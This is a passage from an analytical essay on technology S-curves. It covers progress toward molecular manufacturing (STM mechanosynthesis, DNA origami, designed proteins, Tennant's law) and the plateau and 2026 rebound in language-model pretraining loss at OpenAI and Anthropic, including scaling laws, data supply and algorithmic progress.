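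Smalley's last objection was better. He accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". According to calculations Drexler cited from *Nanosystems*, well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Neither man had experiments that could settle the matter.

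Freitas and Merkle also predicted that the first molecular assembler would be built in 2015–2019. The first self-copying machine that people assembled by hand, a set of wooden blocks, dated from 1957, and the first automatic one, built from Lego, came 45 years later, in 2002. They added the same 45 years to the dates of two experiments, in 1970 and 1974, in which biologists had put together living amoebas from parts of several others. The forecast failed, which isn't surprising, since work with wooden blocks and amoebas is no guide to how long it takes to learn to place atoms.

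### The National Research Council's assessment

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, parts move about at random and join where they fit. The council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices, and was already used for both. The council also went beyond its instructions and considered Drexler's factories.

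The committee found their feasibility hard to judge, because many of the key ideas had no experimental demonstration. It wrote that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that the structures he described could be built "only by using tools that do not yet exist". It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets. Researchers could calculate the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency in theory, but could not predict them with confidence. The committee recommended funding researchers who could do experiments.

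It also noted a slower route, in which chipmakers would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years if they kept halving the size of the features they print every five years. Factories at the time printed wires 90 nanometres wide, and the narrowest are now about 10. The size has therefore halved every six or seven years, which is behind that schedule. Printing smaller features wouldn't by itself let anyone choose which atoms bond to which.

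### Moving atoms with a tip

The most direct way to place an atom is with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a sharp tip to within about a nanometre of a surface. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre, so the instrument can detect single atoms. The tip can also move them. In November 1989 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. This took about 22 hours, or nearly 40 minutes an atom. Xenon forms almost no chemical bonds, so it is easy to drag but useless as a building material. The letters lasted only because the surface was at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero.

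In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois developed a method that works with strong bonds. They covered a silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen and used current from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. Each removed atom leaves a reactive spot on the silicon. Phosphine gas then reacts only at those spots, and heating fixes phosphorus atoms in the crystal. Physicists have used this method to make a transistor whose working part is a single phosphorus atom, and they hope to use it to build quantum computers.

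Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, call this the only tool that can place such atoms in silicon with atomic precision. Arsenic works even better than phosphorus and ends up in the crystal about 97% of the time. The roadmap lists writing speed and tip reliability among the main obstacles to larger systems. The method is also limited to elements for which chemists have found a suitable gas. Gas molecules arrive at random angles, so the tip controls where the reaction happens but not how the molecule lands.

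Mechanosynthesis would control both. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has recently done it repeatedly. A metal tip normally ends in an unknown arrangement of atoms, so no two tips react alike. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) therefore reversed the usual roles of tip and surface. They scattered identical tall molecules over a silicon surface and used a flat silicon crystal as the probe. Each molecule serves as a tip of known structure, and building takes place on the end of the probe.

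The molecule is a rigid cage standing on three legs. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. An operation goes as follows:

1. A voltage knocks off the iodine, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive.
2. The researchers line up the molecule with the chosen spot on the probe and set the voltage to zero.
3. They move the two sides together and apart, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time, until a new image shows that something has changed.

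When they aimed at a single hydrogen atom on the probe, the molecule removed it in 27 of 28 trials.

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had used the same molecule to add atoms. They first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms, then pressed the molecule's carbon pair against the gap. The carbon bonded to the silicon and came off the germanium as the molecule pulled away. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They also placed carbon on top of carbon, making chains of four atoms. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

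Building two four-atom chains side by side takes four steps, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 70% chance of finishing without an error. At 93% a step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. The most common identified error was removing a neighbouring hydrogen atom instead of adding carbon, which happened in 9 of 351 operations. Another 11 produced one-off results that the researchers couldn't explain.

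A companion paper tests the sticky fingers problem almost directly. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, pressed the same molecule against bare silicon without the protective hydrogen. By their calculations, the carbon's bonds to the germanium and to the silicon are almost equally strong, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. As the molecule pulled away, it left its carbon behind in only 54% of trials, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers then replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more firmly, at 5.49 electronvolts, and shortened the legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials. (With that many trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%.)

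So chemists can adjust a tool's stickiness. Blue and colleagues used the new molecule to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape at 77 kelvin, which liquid nitrogen can provide. When one operation left a loose silicon atom, they removed it with another, a simple form of error correction. Smalley's list of reliable reactions is no longer empty, but it is still short. The company's tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms, all on one type of crystal surface.

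The operations are also slow. Cowie and colleagues don't give a time per operation, but each one uses up a molecule and requires several images, which typically take minutes. If an operation takes ten minutes, the rate is 600 million times slower than the one in *Nanosystems*.

### Folding DNA

Another approach makes billions of copies at once but gives up control over individual operations. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology introduced DNA origami, which starts with a single strand of about 7,000 DNA letters, taken from a virus. The designer adds more than 200 short strands, each of which matches separate stretches of the long one and pulls them together like a staple. The mixture is heated, then cools for up to two hours while the long strand folds into the planned shape, such as a star or a smiling face about 100 nanometres across.

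Every staple has a known position, so it can hold a dye, a protein or a gold particle at a particular place. Rothemund's shapes had about 200 such places, spaced about 6 nanometres apart, which is much larger than the width of a single atom.

In Rothemund's best designs, about 90% of the copies had the right shape, but a copy with the right shape can still lack parts. In 2018 Maximilian Strauss and colleagues found that a given staple was present and usable in 48 to 95% of copies, depending on its position. Even if all 200 staples reached 95%, only about one copy in 29,000 would be complete. Yields also fall as structures get larger. In 2017 a group at Caltech joined 64 DNA squares into a copy of the Mona Lisa with an area of about half a square micrometre, and about 2% of the pictures were complete.

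Folded DNA can also move. In 2018 researchers in Munich built a 25-nanometre DNA arm that an electric field turns in milliseconds. This is a positioning device that assembled itself, as Drexler's strategy requires. But DNA is flexible and falls apart when heated, and such an arm isn't precise enough to target one atom rather than its neighbour.

### Designing proteins

Cells have always made molecular machines from proteins. A bacterial ribosome joins 15 to 20 amino acids a second, drawn from 20 kinds, and makes a mistake about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 it adds. At one mistake in 3,000, about 90% of proteins 300 amino acids long have no mistakes. The chain of amino acids then folds by itself, and its shape determines what it does.

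For decades, the obstacle was working out which protein sequence would fold into a desired shape. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed the first protein with a fold unknown in nature. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the reverse problem of predicting the shape from the sequence. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half.

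AI then changed protein design as well. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, generates new protein shapes much as image generators make pictures. In the group's tests, 19% of the proteins designed to attach to a given target did so, compared with well under 1% for earlier methods. In 2025 the group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction with several steps, though much more slowly than the best natural enzymes.

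Designed proteins come closest to the programme Drexler set out in 1981. In 2003 he still recommended starting with self-assembled machines in water and using them to build more precise ones. Papers the Foresight Institute (2007) collected for a technology roadmap covered DNA, proteins and scanning probes. But nobody has yet used a designed protein to build a stiffer, more precise machine. Most of the money goes into medicines, which need soft molecules that work in water.

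| Technique | What it places | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging xenon (1989) | Single atoms, almost unbonded | About 40 minutes each | Correctable by moving the atom again |
| Removing hydrogen | Spots for phosphorus or arsenic atoms | About 1,300 spots a second | 3% of arsenic atoms fail to enter the crystal |
| Mechanosynthesis (2026) | Pairs of carbon atoms | Probably minutes each | 3–16% |
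| DNA origami | About 200 strands per shape | Up to 2 hours for billions of copies | 5–52% of copies lack a given strand |
| Ribosomes | Amino acids in a chain | 15–20 a second each | 0.01–0.1% |

Mechanosynthesis forms strong bonds and gives the finest control, but it is slow. DNA origami and ribosomes work much faster, but only with soft materials in water.

### Tennant's law

In the 1990s Donald Tennant, a researcher at Bell Labs, compared tools that write patterns one point at a time, such as electron beams. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* gives the relationship he found as

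area written per second = k × R⁵

where R is the size of the smallest feature. In 1995 the constant k was about 4.3 when R is in nanometres and the area in square nanometres.

The fifth power combines two effects. If features are ten times finer, each square centimetre holds 100 times as many points, and each point takes about 1,000 times as long to write, because writing time rises as the point's volume shrinks. One reason is that a narrower electron beam carries less current, but even the smallest point needs enough electrons for chance variations to average out. The whole pattern therefore takes about 100,000 times as long to write.

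| Smallest feature | Area written per second | Time for 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 43 billion nm² | 39 minutes |
| 10 nm | 430,000 nm² | 7.4 years |
| 1 nm | 4.3 nm² | 740,000 years |

Tennant's law describes a pattern in past tools, and better engineering raises the constant in it. *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography*, by Zyvex Labs, which sells equipment for removing hydrogen with tips, gives a point size of 0.768 nanometres (two atoms by two) and a tip speed of up to 1 or 2 micrometres a second. At 1 micrometre a second, a tip covers about 770 square nanometres a second. This is about 670 times what the 1995 formula predicts for points of that size, but a square centimetre would still take 4,100 years. The loss of speed from shrinking features also stops growing at this scale, because no feature can be smaller than an atom.

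This is the time for removing one layer of hydrogen. A solid object one centimetre thick has tens of millions of atomic layers.

### Many tips, copies and self-assembly

The obvious remedy is to use many tips at once, each writing its own small square of the full pattern. Electrons from a scanning tip cross such a short gap that neighbouring tips shouldn't disturb each other, so a thousand tips should write a thousand times as fast as one. Adding more electron beams helps little because their electrons repel one another. Zyvex Labs cites a machine with 262,144 beams that writes only ten times as fast as a single beam.

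Writing a square centimetre in an hour would take about 36 million tips. Each tip and the motor that raises and lowers it would have to fit in a square 1.7 micrometres wide, and micromachined motors are normally much larger than that. Tips also pick up stray atoms and become blunt. If 1% of them failed during a run, 360,000 squares would be spoiled. Slight drift would misalign the edges of the rest. This assumes that the tips only remove hydrogen. With mechanosynthesis, each tip would also need a fresh molecule for every operation.

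Another remedy is to write a pattern once and copy it. Zyvex Labs wants to use tips to make stamps for nanoimprint printing, which presses a pattern into a soft film. About ten years ago it made stamps with features of 8 to 10 nanometres, about ten times coarser than the pattern its tip had drawn, because later steps blurred the pattern. Copying solves the speed problem, but it repeats every flaw in the stamp and loses the atomic precision that was the reason for using a tip.

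Self-assembly avoids serial writing because all the parts move into place at the same time, but larger products are less likely to be free of errors. If each part has a probability p of going wrong, a product with n parts is perfect with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With one error in 1,000, a product of 1,000 parts is perfect 37% of the time and a product of 10,000 parts about once in 22,000. According to the National Research Council, the error rate is hard to improve because the random motion that brings the parts together also causes some of the mistakes. Cooling the mixture reduces errors but soon makes assembly too slow.

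Factories and cells can limit errors by checking parts at each stage and assembling only the good ones. When a cell copies its DNA, the copying enzyme picks a wrong letter about once in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair then reduce the errors to around one in a billion. Molecular machines can therefore be extremely accurate if they include parts that detect and remove mistakes.

Accuracy matters even more in Drexler's solution, machines that build more machines. If one machine takes a million placements to build and any error ruins it, an error rate of one in a million would leave only 37% of the copies working. Without error correction, the 7% error rate of carbon placement would have to fall about 70,000-fold to reach even that rate.

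### Whether it is on an S-curve

Some of these techniques are clearly improving. Designed proteins went from rare successes to routine ones in about 20 years, and the tip methods for silicon advanced from removing hydrogen in the 1990s to making working single-atom transistors in 2012. But they are improving at other jobs, such as making medicines and quantum devices, so their progress is a poor guide to when a machine will be able to build a kilogram of anything atom by atom.

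Molecular manufacturing doesn't seem to be blocked either. The "fingers" problem Smalley raised is not an obstacle, and the 2026 experiments show that chemists can design a tool to hold on or let go. Progress in the more than 40 years since Drexler's first paper amounts to 18 carbon atoms. But few people have worked on mechanosynthesis for most of that time, so the slow progress may reflect a lack of effort as much as a limit of the technique.

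I would therefore place molecular manufacturing before the start of an S-curve.

An S-curve for molecular nanotechnology would begin with a machine that does the whole job badly, as the first filament lamps did for lighting, but no such machine exists. The closest thing to a measure of progress is the number of bonded atoms a tool can place per hour at a given error rate. The carbon experiments may provide the first data point, but one year of results from one company is too little to show a trend. If the number rises steadily over the next few years, the slow early part of a curve will have begun.

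The argument that new techniques take over from old ones assumes a working technique that people use, pay for and eventually outgrow. Chip patterning has such a technique, and a scanning tip is a candidate to succeed it, with much finer resolution, though it is far too slow. Molecular manufacturing as Drexler described it has no working technique to succeed. The first one would be an invention, so we can't use the record of successions in other fields to predict when to expect it.

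## Language model pretraining: an apparent plateau and a renewed rise

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. Unlike molecular manufacturing, it already works, and its developers can measure its progress precisely. In late 2024 many people in AI thought it had begun to level off. Figures that OpenAI published two years later show that the company's pretraining barely improved from 2023 to the end of 2025. In 2026 it improved quickly again, so the plateau wasn't a final ceiling.

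### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the text already contains the correct next token.

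Developers test the result on text that they kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average over the text. This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

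No model can reach zero, since nobody can be certain how a sentence like "My favourite colour is" will end.

### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. The loss closely followed a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little text. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original estimates of the constants were inaccurate. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

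Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For a given amount of compute, one split between model size and text gives the lowest loss, and with these constants it is about 20 tokens per parameter. If developers always use the best split, the gap between the loss and the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.18. The table applies this relationship to equal steps of 0.05 in loss.

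| Loss | Gap to the floor | Operations needed | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 | 0.25 | 4 × 10²² | 19 billion | 0.4 trillion | |
| 2.02 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 36 billion | 0.7 trillion | 3.5 times |
| 1.97 | 0.15 | 7.5 × 10²³ | 83 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5 times |
| 1.92 | 0.10 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 270 billion | 4.6 trillion | 10 times |
| 1.87 | 0.05 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 trillion | 30 trillion | 49 times |

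The first step takes 3.5 times as much compute and the last takes 49 times as much. Halving the gap always takes 49 times as much compute. The largest models in the original data had about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows are a long extrapolation.

This is a power law with a floor. Unlike an S-curve, it has no slow start or inflection point, because the loss falls fastest at the beginning and then more and more slowly. It also doesn't include time. If developers multiply compute by five every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by a quarter every year. If they stop increasing compute, the loss stops falling and a graph of loss against time goes flat, even though the law hasn't changed, so Foster's advice to plot performance against effort applies here too.

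The law also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. A drop of just 0.05 may make a model accurate enough to follow a long proof. When OpenAI released its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How much text there is

The table's last row requires 30 trillion tokens, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their figure excludes poor-quality pages and allows for several training passes over good ones. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

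A model with the best split between size and training text would need the full 300 trillion tokens only at about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. But developers deliberately train smaller models on far more text than that split requires, because smaller models cost less to run for millions of users. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to 100 times for leading models. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, a model would need the full stock at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is within reach of today's data centres.

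One way round the shortage is to reuse text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on repeated data and found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text. In their fitted formula, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to 3.7 times as much new text, forty passes to about 15 times as much, and any number of passes to at most about 16 times as much. Villalobos's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some repetition, so it can't simply be multiplied by these figures.

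Selecting better text also helps, but it means repeating that text more. A developer who keeps only the best tenth has to go over it ten times as often. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, clean collection give worse results than fewer passes over a larger, messier one.

The third way is synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade if each generation learns only from the output of the one before, with rare facts and phrasings disappearing first. Other researchers soon found that keeping the original human text in the training data, as developers normally do, largely avoids this damage. Training on reworded text can even work better than repeating the originals. For its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot compared ten passes over a set of documents with one pass over ten rewordings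 of each. On a test of factual knowledge, training on the repeated originals gave 23.8% correct answers and training on the rewordings gave 28.9%. Rewording gets more out of existing text but adds no new facts. In mathematics and programming, however, a model can produce new solutions and a computer can check them.

Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. They warn that if it adds little, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because selecting better data from a fixed stock can only help so much. They have no particular reason to expect this, and OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that a shortage of text isn't yet holding the company back.

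### The plateau

In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the reports by saying "there is no wall".

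Outsiders couldn't settle the argument because the leading companies kept their losses secret. Then, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted rival developers to agree on common limits based on the measure. The test text is part of OpenAI's own program code, which the company keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the numbers are much lower than those in the table above.

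The figures below come from two summaries, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave the correct token.

| Model | Release | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% |
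| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| The level at which models began to produce major results in mathematics | 2026 | 0.76 | 46.8% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. So people who described a plateau in 2024 were right about OpenAI's releases. Products kept improving because OpenAI was gaining more from the later stages of training. Its first reasoning model, o1, had the same loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable.

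The plateau may not mean that pretraining had reached a limit. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, probably because OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model or on closely related ones. If so, several points on the flat part of the graph come from one pretraining run rather than from repeated attempts to do better.

GPT-4.5, the Orion of the 2024 reports, is the exception. OpenAI did scale it up, and its loss fell, but the company charged 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o and withdrew the model from its API within months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI didn't keep scaling up this way. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New methods for reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the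 pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, still spend $2 million on later stages, and match the original model's performance.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow and expensive, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in programming. OpenAI therefore worked on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI predicted the following month that the pause wouldn't last, because spending on the later stages of training was growing so fast that it would soon match spending on pretraining. Tripling it would then cost nearly as much as tripling the whole budget, so pretraining would be worth scaling up again.

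GPT-4.5 also shows how easy it is to misjudge the floor on loss. *GPT 4.5* reports that the model's developers treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a number should mean about ten times GPT-4's compute. The loss fell by 0.034. Under the scaling law, ten times the compute closes a third of the gap to the floor, which would put GPT-4 about 0.10 above the floor and the floor at 0.81. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8. The calculation is rough because the exponent I used comes from general web text, but it suggests that OpenAI improved its methods or data in 2026 and didn't only train bigger models.

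### The break in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, fitting the point where they met to the data as well. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR's estimates of this factor range from four to ten depending on the method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

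The slower rate, 0.022 a year, averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three years' progress at that rate, and then barely changed. The fit is also flexible for a series of 13 models, because it has two slopes, a level and a free breakpoint, and only a few of the models came out after the break. "Seven times" is therefore a rough estimate, although OpenAI's loss clearly fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before.

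The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that public information already explains most of the jump and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. During those two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining while its stock of chips kept growing. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the research and then used the spare chips for a series of larger runs. The timing is plausible, since five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 and outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs take three or four months.

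This explanation combines a backlog of research with a postponed scale-up, which affect loss differently. Scaling up a model moves it further along the existing scaling curve, while better methods lower the whole curve. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would show how much scale and better methods each contributed.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. METR had estimated earlier in November that AI caused 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is under half after accounting for the extra compute used in experiments. I doubt that AI help caused the break at OpenAI in February, because much of the research behind those models dates from 2024 and 2025, when AI agents were much less useful. AI help could have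 contributed more to the models released in the autumn.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. That matters less than it might seem, because every model faced the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all the scores together. A bias that affects some models more than others would be more serious, and there are several candidates:

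- Developers who put more code into the training mix would lower the loss on code without necessarily making the model better at anything else.
- OpenAI has long used its own codebase to guide decisions. GPT-4.5's developers called it their best test and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). Years of choosing whatever lowers this number could make it fall faster than losses on other text.
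- Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens cover 5% more text each, a model that predicts the same text equally well will have a loss of 0.945 instead of 0.90. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this.

The change of tokens would have made GPT-4o look worse relative to GPT-4, so it could have exaggerated the plateau. It can't explain why the loss fell in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. OpenAI had been using the codebase as a test since long before 2026, so it didn't choose the test for the impressive graph it gave that year.

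A better reason for caution is that, according to Techkoll, METR found no matching acceleration in two general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of its own. METR tentatively suggests that scores on these indices also depend on how well models use long written reasoning, and that OpenAI's progress came more from this in some periods and more from pretraining in others. Overall capability could then rise fairly steadily even if progress in pretraining stopped and started.

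OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of 0.058 a year. If the backlog explanation is right and 2026 was mainly a year of catching up, the fall should slow towards that average once OpenAI has used up the old ideas and the spare chips. If research itself has become faster, the faster rate of 0.156 a year could continue. Pachocki expects further major abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the faster rate and 12 to 17 months at the average one.

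### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve shows whether this pattern was peculiar to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) presented the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led one of the first studies of scaling laws in 2020. Anthropic also tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

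In an update described by Techkoll, METR adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That is hard to reconcile with a limit on the technique, which would have slowed both companies, but it fits the view that OpenAI put pretraining aside for a time and then caught up. Since loss seems to have fallen faster at both companies in 2026, a quirk of OpenAI's test set is also less likely to be the whole explanation. However, both tests use code, so more code in the training mix could have affected them in the same way.

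Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. These Claude models therefore used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4 had three years earlier, an increase that would close only a quarter of the gap to the floor under the scaling law. Outside observers had typically assumed that they used more compute.

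Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A company could therefore use far more compute every year and still train its best model with about as much as before. Someone who tracked only the size of the largest training runs would miss the compute used for experiments, and would see progress with no apparent cause.

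### A few large changes or many small ones

Algorithmic progress should be steadier if it consists of many small improvements than if it consists of a few large inventions, because with large inventions it depends on someone making the next one in time. Each kind of small improvement may still run out.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where this reduction came from. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, which together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. According to published results, other innovations contributed less than another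 factor of 10, so all of them together accounted for a factor of at most 100 out of the 22,000.

Most of the rest depended on scale. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a limited memory of what came before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, gives the model direct access to all the earlier tokens in its input. In Gundlach's experiments, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as compute increased, so its advantage grew with the size of the model. Suppose an LSTM's gap to the loss floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.16, and a transformer's to compute to the power −0.20. Each time the transformer's compute grows 10,000-fold, the LSTM's has to grow 100,000-fold to match the improvement, so the transformer's compute advantage increases tenfold.

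Once they included this effect, Gundlach and colleagues explained a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change to transformers. Much of the rest came from the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann discovered. These two changes therefore account for most of a decade of progress in large models, while small models improved far less than people had assumed. The result relies on extrapolating from small experiments to models many thousands of times larger, where the measured exponents may no longer hold.

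The transformer is thus a full successor to the LSTM, because it starts from a better point and also improves faster with scale. Someone who had compared the two only at small scale would have seen a modest improvement and might have missed the transformer's importance.

No change of that size has followed, at least in public. The small improvements since then are easiest to see in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest in which programmers train a small model to a fixed loss on eight graphics processors as fast as they can. In May 2024 it took 45 minutes. By January 2025, after about 20 records, it took just under three. The best-known change, a new method for adjusting the parameters called Muon, saved about a third of the time or less, and most of the others saved much less. Ten months later the record was about 2.3 minutes. Training speed thus rose fifteenfold in eight months and then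 by about 30% in ten months, as one would expect if people find the easiest improvements first. However, the contest fixes the model's task, the data and the hardware, so participants couldn't turn to better text or a larger scale when other improvements became hard to find.

The training text may have mattered more than any of those tricks. Patel and Han took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different pairings of design and text. The designs ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to select the pages most likely to improve a model. Since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models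 on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, using the better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and using the better designs was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Together, the gains multiply to about 44 times, with data accounting for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. A new data collection therefore helped both old and new designs.

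This doesn't show that data matters most for the leading models. GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. Bad text harms small models more because it takes up their limited capacity, while large models have room for almost any text. The main benefit of newer designs may be that they work at large scale without running out of memory or becoming unstable, which tests on small models can't show. Gundlach's results suggest this too, since the most valuable design change gave its full benefit only at large scale.

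The size of the budget also helps explain why estimates of the yearly rate differ so much. A factor of 44 in six years averages 1.9 a year. In the 2025 study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would compound to a factor of nearly 47,000 in six years. They studied far larger models, and their measure of capability included everything that happens after pretraining, so gains from reasoning models count towards the sixfold figure but not towards Patel and Han's. The sixfold estimate also depends on outsiders' guesses of how much compute each model took. If those guesses have been too high for recent models in particular, as Kaplan's remarks suggest, then algorithmic progress has been even faster than sixfold a year.

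## Reasoning models: a second technique added to the first

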